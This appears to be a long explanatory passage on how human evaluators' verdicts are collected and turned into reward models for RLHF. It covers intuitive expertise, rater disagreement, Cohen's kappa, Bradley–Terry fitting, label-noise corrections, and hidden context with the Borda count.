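Even experts check only some of what they doubt. Weber and colleagues describe an earlier study in which eight mathematicians checking proofs were unsure about 77 steps. They proved 15 of these steps, sketched an informal argument for 33, and tried a few examples, sometimes only one, for 19. Deciding which doubts to pursue and when to stop takes intuition, a sense of what is right or wrong that comes without deliberate reasoning.

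Daniel Kahneman studied biases in judgement, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuitive judgements can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, so that similar cases tend to turn out alike, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence can't replace either condition, because people can feel sure of an intuition even in a field where there was nothing to learn.

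Chicken-sexers, an example that Inglis and Alcock mention, fit the description well. They tell male from female day-old chicks with more than 98 percent accuracy but cannot explain how. The cues are physical, and each chick's sex determines whether a trainee's answer is right or wrong.

Chess meets both conditions for many positions. The rules never change, similar patterns recur across games, and a player can use a chess program to find the mistake soon after losing a game. Results alone give poorer feedback, because a bad move often wins against a weak opponent. A player's intuition may also be less reliable in positions unlike those people usually reach, and a strong program may steer the game towards such positions.

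Code review meets the conditions only in part. A reviewer who misses a common slip, such as a loop that runs once too often, may hear about it within days when a test fails or a user complains. After enough of these corrections, the reviewer can spot the slip at a glance. But if a design makes a program hard to change, the trouble may take three years to appear, and by then the reviewer may have left. Nobody sees how the rejected design would have fared. A reviewer can therefore have a well-trained intuition about bugs and an untrained one about design, yet feel no difference between the two. Kahneman and Klein called such uneven skill *fractionated expertise*.

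Long-range planning meets the conditions worst. Someone who makes one five-year plan after another sees six results in a 30-year career. Suppose a sound way of planning succeeds 70 percent of the time and an unsound one 50 percent. A planner using the unsound method still has a 34 percent chance of at least four successes in six, compared with 74 percent for one using the sound method. Many planners would therefore finish their careers with a good record and no way of telling that their method was unsound. An experienced planner may still know a lot that is relevant to a plan, such as how long building permits take, but has had little chance to learn which whole plans work.

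Evaluators' explanations of their verdicts do not reliably show whether their intuition is sound, because people are often wrong about how they judge. In earlier interviews, mathematicians said they first skim a proof to get the overall picture, but in Inglis and Alcock's data, mathematicians did not look at the last line until, on average, half of their reading time had passed. One participant said after the experiment that she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements showed otherwise. A written explanation still lets another person check the argument, but it is weak evidence of how the evaluator reached the verdict.

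### When both programs are correct

Skill cannot settle some disagreements, because both outputs work and the choice is a matter of taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied this case with 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but they differed in one of four respects: the number of comments, the extent to which the code was divided into separate functions, readability, or how time and memory use grew with the size of the input. Three evaluators, from a pool of 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering, rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

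One pair contained two versions of a Fibonacci program that were identical except that the second had many more comments. One evaluator gave this pair a 5 and the other two gave it a 1. The researchers measured disagreement as the average gap between every two ratings. The gaps here were 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. The average over the whole dataset was 1.74. It was highest for comments, at 1.93, and lowest for readability, at 1.49.

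These gaps are large. Two people who each picked a whole number from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average, almost exactly the figure for comments. But the programmers' ratings could differ by just as much if half of them firmly wanted many comments and the other half few. Three ratings from three different people are not enough to distinguish firm but opposite tastes from guessing, which would require asking the same person more than once.

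Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing information. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs on which the language model GPT-5 and at least one expert disagreed about complexity, and found that the model and some of the experts had assumed details that the problem did not give. For example, GPT-5 sometimes favoured the program that is faster on typical inputs, while an expert might care about the slowest possible case. The first choice makes sense for a website's search box and the second for an aircraft's controls. The two judges might well have agreed if they had known where the program would run.

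### Verdicts with no stable preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In a well-known 1964 study, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers so weakly related that they probably had no opinion and answered only because someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues sort evaluators' responses into four categories, which the table below illustrates with two or more scores that one person gave to the same output.

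| Category | What lies behind the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
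| Measurement artefact | A failure of the procedure, such as careless reading | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the evaluators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that a leader of an insurrection cannot be a good person | Train on it, and keep differences between people |

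To tell these apart, they propose four tests of consistency. A developer can show someone the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or ask about several items that involve the same value. These tests can identify people who have no preference or form one on the spot, but not people who understand the question differently. If one evaluator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every test.

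The researchers applied some of the tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they cannot show how common genuine preferences are overall. The split between non-attitudes and constructed preferences also depends on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

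In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning, and 16.7 percent of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the evaluators also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent evaluators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests.

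That result shows how much can depend on who stays in the pool, but not that the new verdicts are better, since someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent. People who give mostly high scores also have less room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering this way improves a reward model.

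Someone who picks one output over another in 75 percent of contexts could have a weak preference for it, or could have no preference and tend to pick the option on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a reward model should not learn from the second kind of inconsistency. A defender of ordinary RLHF could argue that inconsistency is harmless because a reward model can learn a weak preference, and they accept this for many constructed preferences.

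All of these data concern manners and values, not logic. Whether a reply is too blunt may depend partly on what people feel when someone asks them, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. An evaluator with no opinion about a proof has failed to find an answer that exists, while a question of taste may not have one. Logical tasks still produce something close to non-attitudes, because a person who cannot follow either of two proofs has to choose one anyway. The reward model receives that guess in the same form as a verdict that took an hour of checking.

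The tests also apply to logic, where they are more informative than they are for taste. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 proofs, judges them again a month later by the same standard, and reverses 20 of the verdicts. One of the two verdicts on each of those 20 proofs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are mistakes, an error rate of at least 10 percent. The developer can learn this without knowing which proofs are valid. The test gives only a minimum, because an evaluator who believes a false theorem may accept the same bad proofs every time.

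### When disagreement is error and when it is information

How a developer should handle conflicting verdicts depends on why the developer asked people for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that evaluators can play.

In the first, *extension*, evaluators stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. They are meant to give the verdict the developer would have given, and the developer can overrule them when they don't. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the evaluator job who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time.

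In the second role, *evidence*, evaluators tell the developer something the developer does not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. If two people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer should listen more to whoever has the relevant expertise. The evidence may also be what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Disagreement is then part of the answer. If 40 percent find the joke offensive and 60 percent do not, a developer who keeps only the majority's verdict loses information the survey was meant to collect.

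Under *authority*, evaluators have the right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose votes count because its members represent the public, not because they know more than others. This approach suits questions that affect everyone and on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Removing evaluators for disagreeing with the majority or the developer would defeat the purpose of asking them.

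A single comparison in a logical task can involve all three roles. Suppose evaluators compare two plans for protecting a town from floods. Engineers should judge whether a barrier of a given height would hold back a given flood, because that is a question of fact. The developer or the client should decide how long the report should be and how it should look. The town's residents should decide how much to spend to avoid a rare disaster. If an evaluator reports only that the first plan is "better", nobody can tell how much each of these judgements contributed. Coyne recommends collecting a separate verdict on each quality from people suited to judge it, with instructions that make their role clear. He suggests that vague instructions may themselves cause disagreement, since one person will try to guess the company's policy while another follows their own conscience.

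Separating the roles also clarifies the dispute over the calculus proof. How much a proof may leave out depends on its purpose, so a developer can set a rule, for example that a proof must justify every swap of a limit and an integral. Setting this rule is extension. Whether a particular proof follows the rule is a matter of fact, and the mathematicians who disagreed about standards might well agree on it.

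Developers of provers and coding agents usually want evaluators' verdicts to be true, rather than to match their own. Coyne allows for this, saying that developers who want to track a fact should choose evaluators for their ability to track it. For this purpose, rejecting applicants who often disagree with the developer works only on problems the developer can judge correctly. On harder problems, it could exclude an applicant who sees a flaw the developer missed.

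### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 proofs:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First grader rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 proofs, or 75 percent. But both accept most proofs, so they would often agree even if neither read a word. If the first grader accepted a random 75 percent and the second a random 70 percent, they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 percent of the proofs and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent, which makes 60 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two evaluators, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

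$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.375.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These graders achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The related statistics Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of evaluators.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all outputs look good. If two graders both accept 90 of 100 proofs and each rejects a different five of the other ten, they agree 90 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 90.5 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The graders never agree that a proof is bad, though they may have been hired to find the bad ones.

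Coyne points out that such statistics suit extension and evidence about facts, where all evaluators should reach the same answer. They are inappropriate when evaluators represent a varied population or have the authority to decide. Mokhova and colleagues avoided them because they were studying taste and did not want to treat one answer as correct.

Where there is a correct answer, people often take agreement as a sign of accuracy. How good a sign it is depends on whether the evaluators make independent mistakes. Suppose that two people choose the better of two outputs, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 73 percent means

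$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.84$. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, for people who are usually wrong.) On these assumptions, evaluators who disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs are still individually right 84 percent of the time, and a majority vote among several of them would do better still.

If people tend to make the same mistakes, a 73 percent agreement rate is weak evidence of their accuracy. On the 27 percent of pairs where two evaluators disagree, exactly one of them is right, which contributes 13.5 percentage points to their average accuracy. On the other 73 percent, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5 to 86.5 percent. The puzzle about Jack, Anne and George shows that frequent agreement can accompany low accuracy in practice. If 72 percent of readers get it wrong,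 two readers chosen at random will agree about 60 percent of the time, usually on the wrong answer.

The calculation also goes wrong when some pairs are harder than others, even if evaluators share no bias. Suppose all evaluators judge the same half of the pairs correctly and can only guess on the rest. Two evaluators will then agree 75 percent of the time. The formula for independent errors would put their accuracy at 85 percent, but it is 75 percent. Developers can avoid the problem by mixing in some items whose answers they know for certain, provided that these are as hard as the others.

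### Agreement on hard professional work

Few published figures on agreement between graders cover work that takes an expert hours or days. OpenAI collected some for GDPval (2025), a test in which AI models attempt tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the results with a human professional's work without knowing which is which. Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the human ones 66 percent of the time. Graders could also call a tie, so the formula above does not apply directly. The figures do not separate disagreement caused by missed errors from disagreement about what a client would like.

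Judging research ideas is harder still, because the work has not yet happened. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 comparisons to test whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The best model matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced human would match them 77 percent of the time. Anthropic explains in its account of the project that people often disagree about proposals, so the team looked for cases where they agreed. Agreement on an ordinary selection of proposals would therefore probably be lower.

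With only 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts. The best model's score of 60 percent is therefore weak evidence that it shared the researchers' taste, especially since it was the highest of several scores. A model with a low score may still reason well but weigh the merits of a proposal differently from these researchers.

The researchers may also have been wrong. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* estimated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Choosing research projects is also more like long-range planning than chess, because results arrive late and nobody learns what the rejected project would have found. The labels record which proposals experienced people prefer. Someone would have to carry out both projects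 in many of the pairs and compare the results to find out how often those people prefer the better proposal.

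## How human comparisons become a reward, and which errors average out

A developer must turn the judgments of fallible people with different tastes into one score per output. Because the standard method cancels errors that point in different directions, a reward model can end up more accurate than the people who trained it, but the errors those people share remain.

### Why people compare outputs instead of scoring them

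Some graders mark more harshly than others, and the same grader may get harsher as the day goes on. Pooling their scores mixes these differences with the differences between outputs. Comparisons avoid this because the grader judges both outputs by the same standard.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people also make fewer errors when they compare. They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and others chose the larger of two items. The researchers then converted each person's scores into comparisons, so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Five of the tasks had known answers:

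| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Differences in how people use the rating scale explain little of this gap, because the researchers compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by scoring both and checking which score is higher. The spelling task is the least encouraging one for logical work. Counting mistakes requires careful reading, as checking a proof does, and people who compared paragraphs were wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent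 for guessing. They also took about a quarter as long as people who scored paragraphs, so they may well have skimmed.

A comparison also carries less information than a score, because it shows which output is better but not by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both scoring and comparing on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons only if they reduce the noise enough to make up for the lost information. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the choice depends on how noisy each method is and how widely the items vary in quality, but not on the number of items or verdicts.

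Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for their robots and Atari games mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also tried training on exact scores computed from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards varied widely in size, while neither method was consistently better on Atari. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) object that comparisons are a very limited form of feedback, since people who teach each other also demonstrate, correct and comment.

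### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, if outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, an evaluator prefers A with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an option that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

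Fitting reverses the calculation. The developer looks for scores that make the collected verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\ell=-\ln P(\text{preferred output beats the other})$$

summed over all comparisons. If 70 percent of evaluators prefer A to B, the average loss is $-0.7\ln P-0.3\ln(1-P)$, where $P$ is the model's probability for A. The loss is 0.69 at $P=0.5$ and 0.76 at $P=0.9$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $P=0.7$. The score difference that gives this probability is

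$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85.$$

If 70% of evaluators prefer A to B, A leads by about 147 points on the Elo scale. If all evaluators prefer A, no finite difference in score minimises the loss, so developers penalise extreme parameters or stop training early.

The fitted difference measures how reliably people choose one output over the other, which may have little to do with how much better that output is. If 95 percent of evaluators prefer the tidier of two equally correct programs, tidiness adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$ to the reward. If a bug that deletes the wrong file is hard to notice, and only 60 percent prefer the program without it, avoiding the bug adds only $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. A tidy program that deletes the wrong file could then outscore an untidy one that works.

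### What averaging repairs and what it makes worse

An error is *random* if it differs independently from verdict to verdict, and *systematic* if it leans the same way across verdicts or evaluators. If each of $n$ evaluators is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table gives the results for an odd number of evaluators in three situations.

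| How often evaluators are right | One evaluator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 30% on every pair, because of a shared misconception | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 80% on four-fifths of the pairs, 30% on the rest | 70% | 79% | 80% |

When evaluators share a misconception, each additional evaluator makes the right answer less likely to win. The mixed case is probably the most realistic and the easiest to misread. A single verdict is as accurate as in the top row, but the majority is almost always wrong on a fifth of the pairs, so its accuracy stops improving at about 80 percent. A developer who checks only the average accuracy of single verdicts cannot tell the mixed case from the top row.

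Most developers cannot afford 25 verdicts on every pair, and many collect only one. A reward model can still average verdicts across pairs that share a feature. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of proofs, one proof divides by a quantity that might be zero. One person judges each pair, and 700 prefer the sound proof. If the network can detect the flaw, the best-fitting penalty for it is again $\ln(700/300)\approx 0.85$, with an uncertainty range of about 0.71 to 0.98. The reward model will then prefer the sound proof even in the 300 pairs where the evaluator chose the flawed one, as long as no other difference between the proofs outweighs the flaw.

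This works only if the network groups proofs by the flaw. If it cannot detect a possible zero, it will fit whatever else distinguishes the preferred proofs, such as their length. Logical tasks make this grouping hard because a tiny change can determine whether an answer is correct. Two programs may differ only in whether a loop condition uses "less than" or "less than or equal to", and a network that treats similar-looking programs alike will score them almost the same.

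A large network can also memorise the 300 mistaken verdicts. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by holding some comparisons back from training. They adjusted the penalty on large parameters so that the loss on the held-back comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Even random errors do harm. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulation in which preferences were close to 50/50 for 10 to 80 percent of the pairs. With more such pairs, the resulting choices fell further short of the best possible ones, and the results varied more between runs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a more hopeful theoretical result by Im and Li, that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

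### How noisy real preference data are

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who gave the verdicts | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
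| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise rates between 5 and 20 percent, but only one of these five datasets falls in that range. The figures are also hard to interpret. In HH-RLHF, some evaluators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, so a flagged verdict may be correct under its evaluator's instructions. A rate near 50 percent may mean only that the classifier could not predict the verdicts.

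A low estimated rate doesn't prove accuracy either. If evaluators consistently make the same mistake, a classifier learns to predict it, so the tool is unlikely to flag it. These estimates are therefore a poor measure of systematic error.

### Defences and what they assume

Developers can first reject evaluators who fail simple checks and rewrite instructions until people understand them in the same way. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for text and images, three people judged each item. After several pilot rounds and clearer instructions, all three agreed about correctness on 75 percent of items, up from 61 percent. Clearer instructions help if people disagreed because they misunderstood the task, but they do not correct misconceptions people already had. Screening people by how often they agree with the majority can do harm, because it removes those who are right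 when most are wrong.

Repeated verdicts on the same pair show how much people disagree about it. If two of three evaluators prefer A, a developer can record a win for A or keep the two-thirds share as a *soft label*. The soft label leads to a modest score difference of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, whereas a recorded win pushes the difference up without limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses soft labels from four public datasets with several verdicts per pair. But a developer who can collect only 5,000 verdicts must choose between five on each of 1,000 pairs and one on each of 5,000 pairs. The second option covers more situations, and it may be just as informative if the reward model averages well across similar pairs.

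Another defence is to ask people to compare the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The method assumes that people can judge pairs that the networks can't predict reliably, but a pair may be uncertain because it is hard for people too. The method also misses misconceptions that people share, because networks trained on the same consistent mistake will make similar predictions, and the developer won't ask about it again.

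Developers can also change the loss to limit the effect of careless verdicts. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5 percent, so the loss from one verdict cannot exceed $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. Without this allowance, a verdict for an option scored 10 points lower than the other would have a loss of about 10 and could distort the fit.

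A more thorough correction assumes that each verdict has a known probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for a verdict and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite verdict, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell-\epsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

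When the loss is averaged over flipped and unflipped verdicts, the $\ell'$ terms cancel, leaving the loss that clean data would have given. For example, if 70 percent of true preferences favour A and 20 percent of verdicts are flipped, the developer sees $0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.3=62$ percent for A. The correction recovers the original share, $(0.62-0.2)/0.6=70$ percent. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the denominator, $1-2\epsilon$, is zero, because verdicts that are flipped half the time contain no information about the true preferences.

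The same correction strengthens a shared misconception. If only 30 percent of evaluators prefer the right answer and the developer again assumes a flip rate of 20 percent, the formula gives an estimated true share of $(0.3-0.2)/0.6\approx 17$ percent. The wrong answer's lead grows from 0.85 to 1.61.

### A noise-tolerant loss on trial

People make more mistakes on some pairs than others, so a single flip rate is unrealistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of DPO that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The estimate is based on the outputs' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and the difference between the scores the model gives them. When the estimate exceeds 50 percent, training can treat the verdict as reversed.

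To test the method, they flipped up to 40 percent of the verdicts in two existing datasets and trained small and medium-sized language models on the result. Whether a verdict was flipped depended on features of the pair. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback for their smallest model. Accuracy is how often the trained model's ranking of two outputs matches the clean test data. Win rate is how often an automated judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

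| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% | 67% | 64% |
| One flip rate for all pairs | 70% | 62% | 48% | 66% | 58% |
| A flip rate for each pair | 73% | 70% | 71% | 67% | 70% |

The new method's accuracy barely fell, while ordinary DPO ended up close to guessing. The correction with a single flip rate did slightly worse than guessing at 40 percent, as one would expect if it strengthens errors that cluster in certain kinds of pairs. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell by only three points, even though it could hardly tell good outputs from bad ones any more, so the judge must have been responding partly to something else. On the other dataset, the new method had a large lead in both accuracy and win rate.

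The test favours the method in one respect, because the flips depended on features that the method can partly observe, such as length. Xu and colleagues also assume that people's underlying preferences are sound and that noise comes mostly from outside sources such as distraction. If someone prefers a flawed proof because it looks convincing, there is no sound underlying preference for the loss to recover.

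Pan and colleagues leave out a chosen share of the verdicts, those that conflict most with verdicts on similar outputs. On HelpSteer with added flips, the reward model explained 31 percent of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 9 percent with ordinary training. When they used the reward models to train a language model, its score on the safety test HarmBench rose only from 72.7 to 74.5 percent. They acknowledge that the method may fail when the noise is systematic, since it assumes correct verdicts are more consistent with one another than wrong ones.

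Many tests of such methods avoid this difficulty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a standard procedure that swaps the verdicts on a fixed share of pairs, chosen uniformly at random. Success on such a test shows only that a method can handle random error.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Suppose A is a correct but dense proof and B is a clearer proof with a mistake in it. Thirty percent of evaluators see the mistake and prefer A, and the rest prefer B. The reward model then scores B 0.85 higher. The margin of error on this difference falls from about 0.43 with 100 verdicts to 0.04 with 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but leaves the ranking wrong.

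*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is whether the evaluator spotted the mistake, but it can also be the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that developers usually treat each verdict as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. The reward model then learns only how verdicts split across that population.

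Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such mixed verdicts ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that in this setting scores each output by how often, on average, evaluators prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. The reason is visible in the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, the wins that the model predicts for each output must add up to the wins it actually had:

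$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b).$$

Raising an output's score raises its predicted wins, so the outputs with the most wins must have the highest scores.

The rule can produce the wrong ranking even when most evaluators are right. Suppose 60 percent of evaluators now see the mistake in B, and we add C, a clumsier version of B with the same mistake. Those 60 percent prefer A to both B and C, the other 40 percent prefer both B and C to A, and everyone prefers B to C.

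| Output | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B (clear but wrong) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C (clumsy and wrong) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score because it beats C every time, although most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that a reward model can misrank outputs even when the majority is right about every pair. In practice, the size of this effect depends on how often each pair of outputs is compared. If the policy rarely produces C, comparisons between B and C will matter little.

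Hidden context does not harm the ranking if the noise it adds is independent for each output and has the same distribution for all of them. The fitted scores then order the outputs by their average value to evaluators. Noise in logical tasks often breaks this condition, because a subtle mistake makes one output look better than it is.

Without the condition, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which output has the highest average value, because they record which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a scheme for students from low-income families, but the few who need the information benefit greatly.

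### When the size of a difference matters

The missing information can hurt even if evaluators agree and make no mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a model that must choose a strategy without knowing which kind of problem it faces. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value | Borda points |
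|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Use a special trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check and backtrack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Each strategy gets two Borda points for coming first on a problem and one for coming second. Checking and backtracking has the highest total value but never comes first, because it is slightly long-winded on the easy problems. The reward therefore favours answering directly, which fails completely on the third problem. Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF has improved reasoning less than manners, since careful habits make answers slightly worse on most problems and much better on a few.

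They also prove that no training method can avoid the problem using comparisons alone. For any starting model, there is some measure of value by which the trained model falls short of the best available one, and the possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies to choose from. An impossibility result remains even if the share of evaluators preferring an output reveals the size of the difference, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. These are worst cases, and the shortfall may be smaller on ordinary tasks. Developers can tell evaluators not to mark down unnecessary backtracking, but only if the developers already know that backtracking is worth encouraging.

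### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context is affecting the verdicts. When they trained one version of their model on only the helpfulness verdicts in the HH-RLHF dataset, it attributed 11 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context. The figure was 23 percent for only the harmlessness verdicts and 47 percent for both sets combined, although they didn't tell the model that the verdicts followed two different instructions.

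They then scored each output near the bottom of its range, so disputed outputs received low scores. They tested this method on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply for 25 percent of these prompts, compared with 13 percent for their best cautious model. Accuracy on ordinary requests for help fell from 68 to 66 percent.

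The same caution could backfire in mathematics. Evaluators may disagree about a correct proof of a surprising result, yet all accept a fallacy that looks familiar. The range only reflects how much they disagree, so it can't show who is right or reveal a mistake they all make.

### Separating errors from goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a developer cannot work out from people's behaviour alone, including their verdicts, what they wanted and where they went wrong. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which contains the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes every bias and limitation. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

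Many combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. For example, an evaluator who prefers the clear but wrong proof may want correct proofs and have missed the mistake, or may want readable proofs and have judged perfectly. They may even want bad proofs to win and be very poor at recognising them. If $R$ and $p$ fit someone's behaviour, so does the opposite reward $-R$ combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof of this result already assumes that the observer can predict everything they will do.

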